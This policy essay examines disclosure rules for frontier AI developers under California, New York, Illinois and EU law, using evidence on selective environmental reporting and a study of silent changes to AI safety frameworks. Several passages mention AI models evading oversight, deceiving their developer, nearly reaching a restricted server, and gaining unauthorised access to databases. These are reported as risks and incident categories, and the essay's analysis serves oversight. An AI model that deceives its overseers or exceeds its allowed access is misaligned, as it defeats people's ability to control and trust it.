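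The American laws address internal use mainly by requiring developers to inform officials. New York and Illinois have adopted California's requirements that large developers cover internal use in their frameworks and send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. The frameworks must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, and how it handles the risk that a model gets around oversight. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule, which in New York and Illinois requires the state's agreement. None of the laws specifies what the summaries must contain.

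New York's original bill had no specific duty concerning internal use, but according to Gluck it defined deploying a model as using it or making it available to others. That definition could have extended the bill's ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models to a developer's own use. The final law adopted California's narrower definition, under which a developer deploys a model only by giving others access to it. Giving access doesn't count if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

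It is unclear whether the EU's rules cover internal use. A developer's duties generally depend on placing a model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this to include using the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. Other internal uses seem to be exempt under Recital 97, an explanatory passage accompanying the AI Act. But ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". It is hard to tell whether "always" overrides the exemption.

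Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. The AI safety lab Apollo Research explains that the Act's article on scope refers to placing general-purpose models on the market, but uses the phrase "putting into service" only for AI systems. The Act also exempts some research and development, so it may not cover these models. However, a summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* suggests that a developer puts an AI system into service when its own staff use it in the EU, and that the Act then arguably covers the model inside the system.

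Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept somewhat broader coverage. Their safety frameworks should cover models they are developing or using as well as those on the market, according to the law firm Kennedys. But they only have to give the AI Office a Model Report before they place a model on the market, according to BCLP, another law firm. The Office may therefore never receive a report on a model that is not placed on the market.

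### What the laws would reveal about Developer A's stronger model

Suppose Developer A trained its unreleased model with 4 × 10^26 operations, sells its flagship in all three states and the EU, and has signed the EU code. By 2028, when the Illinois duties are fully in force, the rules would produce the following information about the unreleased model:

| Rule | What the public would see | What officials would see |
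|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A framework with a general account of how the company manages internal use | Confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| RAISE Act | The same kind of framework, but the law asks for it "in detail" | Similar summaries, which the state may pass to other government bodies |
| SB 315 | The framework, and an auditor's redacted report on whether the company complied | Similar summaries and the redacted audit report |
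| EU rules | Probably nothing specific to the model | The framework, and a Model Report if the internal use counts as placing the model on the market |

Whether the EU's condition applies may depend on details that outsiders cannot see. If the model writes code that the flagship service depends on, Developer A might be using it for a process essential to its customers, but if the model only helps researchers with experiments, the company has a much better case for an exemption.

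None of the American laws requires Developer A to tell the public that the stronger model exists, since its framework can describe how it manages "internal models" without naming one. The Illinois audit is the only required public check on whether the company follows its rules for internal use, but the auditor could confirm that it does without revealing what the model can do.

Some details would be too dangerous to publish, but a short public entry could safely state that Developer A uses a model more capable than its flagship, that it has assessed the model for the listed dangers, and when it last sent officials a summary. The entry might help competitors a little, so the company could publish it after a delay, perhaps three months, but it should not be able to wait until the model is released.

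The law could also require information before a model exists. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that developers disclose when they expect to start and finish training, how much computing power they will use, how capable they expect the model to be, whether the training data include biological sequences, and how much time outside testers will have. Some of this would go only to governments, since rivals could use it to guess release dates. Because these disclosures would not depend on release, they would cover Developer A's internal model from the start.

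### Covering the company or the model

The American laws combine the two approaches. A large developer's framework covers all its frontier models, while each transparency report covers only one. A single-model report gives customers and researchers the results they need and is easier to compare with a rival's. But a set of these reports may leave out the models that matter most, just as the programme for power plants left out the small ones.

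A company-wide report can close that gap. If one frontier model brought all of Developer A's models within the rule, the company would also have to account for its distilled models, its combined systems and the model that only staff use. The laws already add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, so that a company can't avoid the $500 million threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. They could similarly treat a developer's models as a group.

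A company-wide report can be too general. A developer might write that its models "pose a low overall risk", and readers would not know whether that was true of its most capable model. The developer might also have to report on hundreds of small models that sort email or translate menus. A practical rule would require developers to list all models above a modest level of ability, including those in use inside the company. They would report full results only for the most capable models and for any others that did badly on a test for a listed danger.

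### The cost for small developers

Broad coverage is proportionally more expensive for small companies, because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. If the full set of duties costs $3 million a year, an invented figure, Developer A would spend 0.15% of its $2 billion revenue on them. A company with revenue of $6 million would spend half of it, and might stop training models or use a larger company's models instead.

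The cost of reporting is a weak objection to covering more of what the largest developers do. Belfield argues that companies already hold the information his proposal covers and that writing it up would cost a small fraction of a frontier training run. The same is probably true of an unprofitable start-up that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so revenue is a poor test of which companies can afford to report. Spending on training would be a better test, though officials would need to check it.

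The objection is stronger against simply lowering the computing threshold. The current one will cover many more models anyway. Only a handful exceeded 10^26 operations when the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts it cites expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover some models that come from smaller companies and are well behind the best. It may also miss models that gain dangerous abilities through better training methods while staying below the threshold.

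California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged in SB 53 that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The EU has more flexibility because it can designate individual models, but officials will have trouble identifying which ones to designate if nobody has to test models below the threshold.

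It would help to require developers of models somewhat below the threshold to run a short, cheap set of standard tests for the most serious dangers and send officials the scores. If the scores were low, the developer would have no further duties. If they were close to those of models the law already covers, the fuller duties would apply, whatever the company's size. The government could pay for small developers' tests so that testing a harmless model doesn't bankrupt a company.

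## Preventing the omission of bad news

A disclosure rule that covers all of a developer's models can still let the developer choose which results to publish. Researchers have caught companies leaving bad news out of environmental disclosures by comparing the disclosures with other records of the same events, such as newspaper articles or fuel accounts. Outsiders rarely have a second record of what happened inside an AI company, so an AI disclosure rule has to make omissions visible in the disclosure itself.

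### What 23 top-graded reports left out

*Sustainability reports as simulacra* (Boiral, 2013) checked 23 reports by mining and energy companies against the news. All 23 had one of GRI's two top grades, as did the 12 mining reports that Boiral and Henri compared. GRI required such reports to give a balanced account, and outside auditors had checked most of them. Five researchers found 116 events in 2007, such as spills, explosions and conflicts with local residents, in which one of the companies seemed to be at fault. Each event fell under a GRI indicator and appeared in at least two independent sources.

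The companies clearly reported 10% of these events. They did not mention 54%, and they described the other 36% so vaguely or partially that a reader would have had trouble recognising the problem. The paper's abstract puts unreported events at 90%, but that figure includes the events that were described vaguely or partially.

BP was among the more open companies, since it reported paying a $12 million fine in Alaska. RWE, a German energy company, was under investigation by the European Commission for abusing its position in the gas market. It wrote at length about fair competition and mentioned only that the Commission wanted independent companies to run its networks. Shell had the most omissions. For example, it didn't mention that the French competition authority had accused it of colluding with other oil companies over the price of kerosene on the island of Réunion. Newmont presented its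 Yanacocha gold mine in Peru as a leader in human rights, although Oxfam and other groups had accused the mine of contaminating drinking water and violating indigenous people's rights. The 23 reports contained well over a thousand photographs on social and environmental themes, but only ten clearly showed pollution.

Some of the 116 events were accusations that may have been false. Boiral argues that GRI's principles required companies to respond to them anyway, because the people affected were asking for answers. Newspapers also pay more attention to large companies and dramatic events, so the 116 events are not a representative sample of everything that went wrong. Deciding what counts as vague also takes judgement, though much less is needed to see that a report doesn't mention an event at all.

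### Reported cuts and actual emissions

From 1994 the US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Participants could report on the whole company or on a single project. They could compare their emissions with those of a past year or with an estimate of what they would otherwise have emitted, and they could report a cut in total emissions or in emissions per unit of output.

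*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared what electric utilities reported to a voluntary emissions registry with the fuel records they had to file with federal energy regulators. A company officer and an independent accountant both had to certify the fuel figures. Carbon capture was not yet practical, so researchers could calculate a utility's carbon dioxide emissions from its fuel. As a group, the utilities in the registry reported reductions while their emissions rose. Emissions fell at utilities that did not take part. Joining the registry had no significant effect on how much carbon a utility emitted per unit of electricity.

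The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) describes an earlier version of the study, which covered 550 reports. In 323 of them, the utility's emissions had actually increased. Lyon said the companies were taking advantage of lax rules, not lying. For example, a utility whose emissions rose from 10 million to 10.5 million tonnes could truthfully report a cut of 200,000 tonnes at one plant that had switched from coal to gas. The Department of Energy closed this loophole in 2006 by requiring company-wide figures.

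Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, followed 54 utilities from 1995 to 2003 and found that many exaggerated their emissions cuts and many others understated them. Growing utilities, which needed regulators' approval to expand, were more likely to exaggerate. Utilities in deregulated markets were more likely to understate their cuts, especially when profits were low, perhaps because they didn't want shareholders to think they were wasting money on the environment.

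Whether a result is bad news depends on the reader. An AI developer might tell customers that its model is excellent at finding software flaws, but the same result could alarm a regulator worried about cyberattacks. A developer writing for customers may publish this result and leave out how easily people can bypass the model's safeguards.

### Which companies disclose selectively

Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured selective reporting at 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They used estimates from Trucost, a research firm, of each company's pollution and resource use, and of the damage each item did. For each company, they took the share of items it published and subtracted the share of the total damage that those items caused.

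In their example, a railway company publishes figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81%, but these account for only 51% of the damage. Its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means the company has mostly disclosed the less harmful items, and a negative score means it has mostly disclosed the more harmful ones.

Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. They had more to hide, but campaigners and regulators also watched them more closely. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) concludes that the fear of being caught outweighed the temptation to look good. The number of environmental groups in a company's home country and the strength of civil liberties there had no overall effect on how selective it was, but both seemed to restrain the most damaging companies. Companies with shares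 listed on a foreign stock exchange were also less selective.

The average score in the study was negative both for companies with a foreign listing (−0.106) and for those without one (−0.051), so the published figures tended to cover more of the damage than a random choice of items would have. The study therefore doesn't show that most companies hide their worst pollution. Trucost estimated damage from each company's revenue in each industry, so a high estimate may reflect the company's size and business more than its conduct.

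Kim and Lyon found that utilities under more pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join the registry, which is consistent with the idea that scrutiny helps. However, in the 2007 version of their study, they reported that participants tended to be in states with more members of such groups, so the result seems sensitive to the method of analysis. The evidence on scrutiny is suggestive but correlational.

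### Why readers don't assume the worst

Companies tend to volunteer information that improves their reputation. In theory, readers could counter this by treating silence as a sign of bad results. Suppose three developers have run the same safeguard test and found failure rates of 1%, 5% and 9%, and that readers assume any silent developer has the average rate of all the silent developers. The developer with the 1% rate will publish, because readers would otherwise assume its rate is 5%. The remaining two average 7%, so the developer with the 5% rate will publish as well. Readers can then work out that the last developer's rate is 9%.

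This argument works only if readers know that all three developers ran the test. A developer that reports no result may never have run it, or may have a good reason to withhold the result, such as protecting the public from dangerous information. Assuming the worst would then be unfair to an honest developer. Most readers don't assume the worst anyway, and many will not notice that a test is missing from a system card of more than a hundred pages. Kim and Lyon also found that some utilities played down good news, which is another reason not to assume that a missing result is a bad one.

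Readers can interpret a missing test result more easily if a disclosure rule specifies which tests a developer must run. For example, if readers know that Developer A tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, they can expect it to explain why it left out the result.

### What AI developers leave out

A late or missing system card is the easiest omission to spot, because anyone can check whether one was published by the model's release date. California already requires a transparency report by the time of release, and New York will from January. Unpublished tests are much harder to detect, even in a report that gets full marks under STREAM.

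When a developer reports no result for a test, readers often can't tell whether it skipped the test or withheld a bad score. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as fairness and privacy.

The broadest review of what developers disclose after release is Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). It draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess 13 providers of general-purpose models. The providers, listed in Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and smaller organisations such as Cohere and the Allen Institute for AI. The review covers 19 activities, grouped into four practices: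 sharing information about how people use the models, supporting research on the models' effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing users' feedback.

The leading providers had made significant progress over the year in sharing usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The other providers had made only limited progress in reporting incidents and violations. These grades measure change rather than openness, so a provider that was already open might get a low grade.

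The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but nobody outside AI companies knows how often harms and serious incidents occur. Companies do publish some unflattering information, such as warnings that AI could hurt entry-level workers, but none has published research on the risk of worker abuse or on how it sources labour. Some voluntarily report security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society.

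Child sexual abuse material is an exception. Providers report cases in which people upload or generate it, probably because American law requires online services to report such material when they find it. The prevalence of other misuse is unknown.

Partnership on AI also finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients, and argues that private disclosure cannot create the trust that public disclosure can. Anthropic provides an example of both public and private disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reports that, as of November 2025, the company regularly published reports on attempts to misuse its Claude models and had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its basic standard. But the Institute found no information on a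 framework for reporting serious incidents. It is easier for a company to describe a criminal's misuse of its model than its own mistake, particularly if the company stopped the criminal.

### Twenty tests at Developer A

Suppose Developer A runs 20 tests on its flagship model before release. The model passes 15 and fails five. The company publishes 12 of the passes and none of the failures, so the system card shows a perfect record without containing a false statement.

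Suppose also that a new law could list ten of the 20 tests. The model failed three of the listed tests, one on biological weapons and two on hacking, and two unlisted tests of whether it would manipulate its users. The table shows what each remedy would reveal on its own.

| Remedy | What the public would learn | What officials would learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 passes | 12 passes |
| Fixed list with an answer for every item | Three of the five failures | Three of the five failures |
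| Number of tests run | Eight results are missing | Eight results are missing |
| Compulsory incident reports | Nothing new | Nothing new, unless a similar failure occurs outside a test |
| Reasons for redactions | Nothing new, because the company redacted nothing | Nothing new |
| Confidential filing of all results | Nothing new | All five failures |
| Whistleblower channel | Probably nothing | Whatever an employee reports |

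A fixed list of what to report is the most direct remedy, but it can fail. The companies in Boiral's study had GRI's list of indicators and still left out events that the indicators covered. A list for AI developers should require them to enter the result, "not run" or "withheld" for each test, and to give a reason for either of the last two. Officials could reject a submission with a blank entry.

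Reporting the number of tests run is useful because the count includes tests that nobody thought to put on the list. If Developer A publishes 12 passes and reports that it ran 20 tests, a reader knows that the model failed between zero and eight of them. Combining the count with the fixed list narrows the range. Suppose seven of the 12 passes were for unlisted tests. Developer A would then publish those seven and all ten listed results, for a total of 17, including three failures. The reader would know that the model failed between three and six tests. In this example, it failed five.

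Developer A could manipulate the count by combining several tests into one, or by repeating a test until the model passes. If an inadequate safeguard has a 30% chance of passing a short test, it has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7^5). The count should therefore include every run, and the developer should record each planned test before starting it. To address a similar problem in medical research, leading journals have generally refused since 2005 to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register in advance.

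The best objection to publishing the count is that it could discourage testing. Engineers often run quick, exploratory tests to look for problems, and managers might tell them to stop if every failure had to be made public. A developer can also avoid failures by choosing easy tests. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to publish every result from the listed tests, give officials the exploratory results in confidence, and publish only the number of those. Some developers might still explore less, but they would have to disclose any listed test they skipped.

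### Incident definitions and deadlines

Mandatory incident reports cover events that developers would otherwise have the strongest reason to keep quiet. How useful they are depends on how the law defines an incident. California and New York define it by the same four categories, while the EU's AI Act defines it differently.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
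| First report to officials | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's guide, gives the California deadline and adds that a developer must tell a law-enforcement or public-safety agency within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate text has the same rule. The Future of Life Institute explains that the EU's deadlines come from its Code of Practice, which also requires an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In New York, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to.

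New York's deadline is also stricter than California's because Developer A could not delay it by putting off a formal decision that an incident had occurred. The 72 hours would start once the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had. This earlier start could make initial reports less accurate, so New York would do better to require an update when the facts change.

The biggest gap in the American definition is that it leaves out near-misses. If someone stole the weights of Developer A's most capable model, the theft would not count as an incident in California or New York until it led to death or injury. By then, the thief might have been using the model for months. Aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions because they can learn from them before anyone dies. AI rules could similarly count any theft of a frontier model's weights as an incident.

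The deception category covers some near-misses. Suppose that on March 1, 2027, Developer A discovers its internal model's near-miss with the restricted server. If the company decides that day that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, it must report the event to New York by March 4 and to California by March 16. If its managers reasonably conclude that the risk was no higher, it need not report the event to either state. The event probably wouldn't meet the AI Act's definition, because it caused no harm.

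Ziosi and colleagues note that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and have gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more common, and argue that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious ones. A requirement to report every unauthorised access, however minor, would give officials many trivial reports, but it would let them judge which ones mattered.

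The public can report incidents in both states, which may help when a customer notices a problem before the developer does. New York officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

### Redactions and confidential filing

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without giving away what it is protecting, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York has the same rule.

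Under these rules, Developer A has to explain why it blacked out the failed test on biological weapons, but it could avoid this by never mentioning the test. Both states do require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and both prohibit materially misleading statements about such risks. Reporting a perfect record based on 12 of 20 tests might well be misleading, but officials would first have to learn about the other eight, and Developer A could argue that it had acted in good faith. The fixed list would make the redaction rule more effective, because the developer could no longer leave out a listed test without saying so.

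Having developers keep the unredacted version for five years helps only if someone asks for it. It would be simpler to require developers to send it to officials when they publish the redacted one. Officials could then decide whether public safety justified each redaction, although they would need staff who understand the tests.

Confidential filing is the best way to handle details that officials may need but that are dangerous to publish, such as exactly how testers got past a safeguard. New York exempts incident reports and summaries of the risks of internal use from its public-records law. Its officials must limit access to the summaries, but they can share both kinds of document with other government bodies and must consider sharing them with the attorney general.

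The drawback of confidential filing is that it removes the scrutiny that seems to restrain selective reporting. Boiral could check companies' claims against newspaper stories, and environmental groups could check them against pollution records. If the only full account of a failed test is in a government file, outsiders depend on officials having the time and the will to act on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a few months before SB 53 became law, based its principles on "trust but verify", but confidential filing allows only officials to verify what a developer tells them.

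Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for secrecy than protecting public safety. A rival might learn something valuable from the details of how Developer A improved its safeguards, but very little from the fact that its flagship model failed two hacking tests. Even that fact, however, may prompt attackers to look for the flaw. Developer A should therefore have a fixed period, perhaps three months, to fix the problem before it has to publish the result. Without a deadline, a company that never fixed the flaw would never have to disclose it.

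### Employees who know what is missing

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has left something out. California law protects employees who assess, manage or address the risks of frontier models when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give the person who made the report monthly updates. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

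The protection is narrower than some campaigners wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill reduced the number of people it covered and weakened its safeguards. A safety researcher at Developer A who knew about the five failures would probably be covered, but a salesperson who happened to hear about them might not be. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState) reports that New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own.

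Whistleblowing also depends on someone risking a career, so it is a poor way to collect routine test results. It works better with a fixed list of tests. An employee who sees "not run" beside a test she ran can point to a specific false statement that officials can check quickly. Without the list, she would have to persuade them that an omission was serious enough to break the law.

### What a public summary should keep

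When the full report goes to officials, the public summary should still let an outsider see how much bad news there is and where. It should include at least:

- the number of tests run, passed and failed for each listed danger
- whether any result crossed a threshold in the developer's safety framework
- whether the developer changed anything after a failure, and what happened when it ran the test again
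- what it withheld, why, and which officials have the full version
- the exact model version and the dates of the tests

Developer A could meet this standard in a paragraph stating that it had run 20 tests on the flagship and that the model had failed one on biological weapons, two on hacking and two on manipulation. It might add that it had fixed both hacking problems and the model had then passed those tests, that it had released the model with the manipulation problem unresolved, and that officials had the details of the biological test. This information would not help anyone make a weapon, but it would give a customer whose users include children a good reason to ask about manipulation.

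Public summaries of incidents need similar detail. From January 2028, New York will join California in publishing anonymised, aggregated information once a year. Aggregation works well for thousands of workplace injuries, but there may be only a handful of AI incidents in a year, and a statement that officials reviewed four of them would be almost useless. The states could instead publish a short entry for each incident that gives its category, whether it involved internal use, whether anyone was hurt and how long the developer took to notice. With so few frontier developers, some readers would guess which company was responsible. That would harm the company, but the public would be harmed more if four developers made the same mistake because none of them had heard about the others' incidents.

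## Tracking commitments and changes to them

A safety framework is mostly a set of commitments, and a developer can drop one without announcing it, just as it can leave out a test result. Many companies dropped their emissions targets for 2020 this way.

### What became of the 2020 emissions targets

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had told CDP they would cut their emissions by 2020. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. Of these companies, 633 reported meeting their targets and 88 (9%) reported falling short. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on an unmet target before its final result was due, although they still answered CDP's questionnaire. Jiang and colleagues call these targets "disappeared".

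Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its target for 2020 in its financial statements for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

A company whose target disappeared had not necessarily failed. Some companies replaced their targets with more ambitious ones, and as a group, the companies whose targets disappeared cut emissions about as much as those that met theirs. But they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years, and 63% of those that had promised to cut their total emissions would have missed the target. The pandemic does little to explain the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

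Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure. The press covered three of the failures, all at companies that had acknowledged them, and none of the targets that disappeared. Failure had no significant effect on share prices, shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental ratings, although announcing the targets years earlier had improved both media sentiment and ratings. However, a later paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), linked 2,417 announcements to falls in share prices.

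FedEx and Kraft Heinz were two of the three companies whose missed targets made the news. Their shares fell by about 4% and 6% respectively after the articles, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. These two cases are weak evidence that a company can do better by silently dropping a target than by admitting it missed one.

Targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. One possible reason is that companies there faced more pressure to meet their targets, so dropping one was less damaging than missing it. If so, laws that hold AI developers to their own frameworks could have the same effect, by leading developers to delete commitments they might otherwise break.

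### Base years and restatements

Climate accounting has rules for some of these changes. A company usually measures its progress from a base year, and under the GHG Protocol it must recalculate that year's emissions if its structure or methods change significantly or if it discovers a significant error. It does not recalculate when its business merely grows or shrinks.

Suppose a manufacturer emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020 and promised a 30% cut by 2030. It then sells a factory that emits 30,000 tonnes a year. Unless the company recalculates its base-year emissions, the sale alone meets the target, even though the factory pollutes as much as before under its new owner. Excluding the factory from the base year lowers that year's emissions to 70,000 tonnes and the target to 49,000, and shows that the company has made no progress.

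The Protocol lets each company decide how large a change must be before it recalculates. The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves corporate climate targets, uses a threshold of 5%. The ISSB's standards also require a company to explain any revision to a climate target. If the company changes how it calculates a measure, it must generally restate last year's figure, which means publishing a corrected version.

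Recalculation cannot make every pair of years comparable. NewClimate Institute's *Transition-specific alignment targets* points out that emissions along a company's value chain also shift as its business model and market share change. In *Emission Impossible*, a July 2026 summary of research by The Conference Board, a business research group, Tonello gives the example of eBay, which had to choose between up-to-date assumptions and comparability with earlier years when new emission factors for transport altered its scope 3 trend.

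Tonello distinguishes three kinds of change to a target. A technical recalibration changes the method but keeps the ambition, and the company should provide a "bridge" from the old figures to the new ones. A feasibility reset changes the deadline or the level because the original assumptions no longer hold. A strategic retreat reduces the ambition or removes the target without a credible replacement. More companies will soon have to say which kind of change they are making, since 58% of the large American companies with scope 1 targets have reported flat or rising scope 1 emissions since 2021.

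### Measuring silent changes to safety frameworks

AI developers have no equivalent of a recalculation rule, and until recently nobody had measured how well they explain changes to their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version that could be found of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's account of its changes. Five developers had published only one version. For the other seven, Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions.

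A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so "we may consult outside experts" counts. A change to a commitment is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who carries it out
- how strongly it binds the developer, for example "will" or "may"
- what the developer discloses, and to whom
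- what happens as a result

Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the developer's account alone. A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments that includes it, but not what happened to it. Otherwise the change is silent.

If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partly announced and *S* the number silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

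- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Developers had published some account of eight of the twelve revisions:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
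| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** | **64%** | **30%** |

The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

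Some important changes were easy to find, but others were not. Meta recorded in its change log that its response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. In the next version, it removed the number and the dates, but its announcement described the definitions as "sharpened". OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling external research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside testing, and did not mention this change in any of the 12 items in its change log.

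Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This share does not measure how much the frameworks weakened overall, partly because it excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. If these count as strengthening, the weakening share falls to about 48%. Zhu also counted a change as weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

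Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore seem about as likely to mention the general area of a change when they weaken a commitment as when they strengthen one, but less likely to make clear what they changed. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write change logs may be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

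Redlines, which are copies of the text with every edit marked, helped with tracking changes. Whether a developer described its changes in a list or in prose made little difference. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found five material changes. The redline showed all five, but in its written summaries Anthropic did not announce, or only partly announced, two of them. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

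### Microsoft's six-item change log

Microsoft's revision had the highest silent rate, and both versions are short enough to compare by hand. Zhu found 21 material changes, of which Microsoft announced three, partly announced five and did not announce 13. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, is (13 + 5) / 21, or 86%. The lenient rate, which counts only unannounced changes, is 13 / 21, or 62%.

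One of the six items in the change log of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers would have to open the 2025 version to learn that the company used to discuss improvements to the framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve.

According to another item in the log, Microsoft adjusted how often it repeats its deeper assessments of dangerous abilities, to match "emerging industry standards". Under the 2025 version, it repeated them at least every six months, but now it does so only if the risk profile of a model already in use changes materially. This might be reasonable, because a model that hasn't changed may not need the same test twice. But outsiders can still find new ways to misuse an unchanged model, and customers cannot learn from the log that the six-month guarantee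 has gone.

The first change in the log adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of dangers Microsoft tracks. The framework sets no thresholds for either because the company is still researching how to test for them. The new version drops a line about automated monitoring of models' chain-of-thought outputs, the intermediate reasoning they write before an answer, but the log does not list this change. It also omits some improvements, such as an extra check for early signs of dangerous abilities after the later stages of training.

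### How far to trust the figures

The most serious limitation of Zhu's study is that every independent coder was a language model. Zhu wrote the rules, used a Claude model to help with the first round of coding, and settled the disputed cases. Other runs of Claude repeated the coding. All the models came from Anthropic, whose own frameworks account for 165 of the 392 changes. Agreement between the models shows they applied the rules consistently, but not that people would have read the documents the same way.

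The models' classifications agreed well with Zhu's on which changes were material and on their direction. Agreement was weaker on whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and in one check of 50 cases, agreement on how developers had announced changes fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is also sensitive to judgement, falling from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

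The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted changed sections rather than changed commitments, the strict rate was 49% and the lenient rate 20%. The overall figures cover only revisions that a developer summarised in its own words, so they leave out Anthropic's redlined revisions, which would count as zero, and xAI's unexplained ones. No one has made a similar count for other kinds of regulated document, so it is hard to tell whether 64% is unusually high.

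Even so, anyone can check the individual examples against the published texts, and the Microsoft case does not depend on a language model's judgement. The study is good evidence that summaries omit a great deal, but much weaker evidence about which developer is worst.

### What the law requires

California and the EU both regulate how developers revise their frameworks:

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
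|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if there is reason to think the framework is inadequate or the developer is not following it |
| What accompanies a change | A justification, if the change is material | A changelog describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date |
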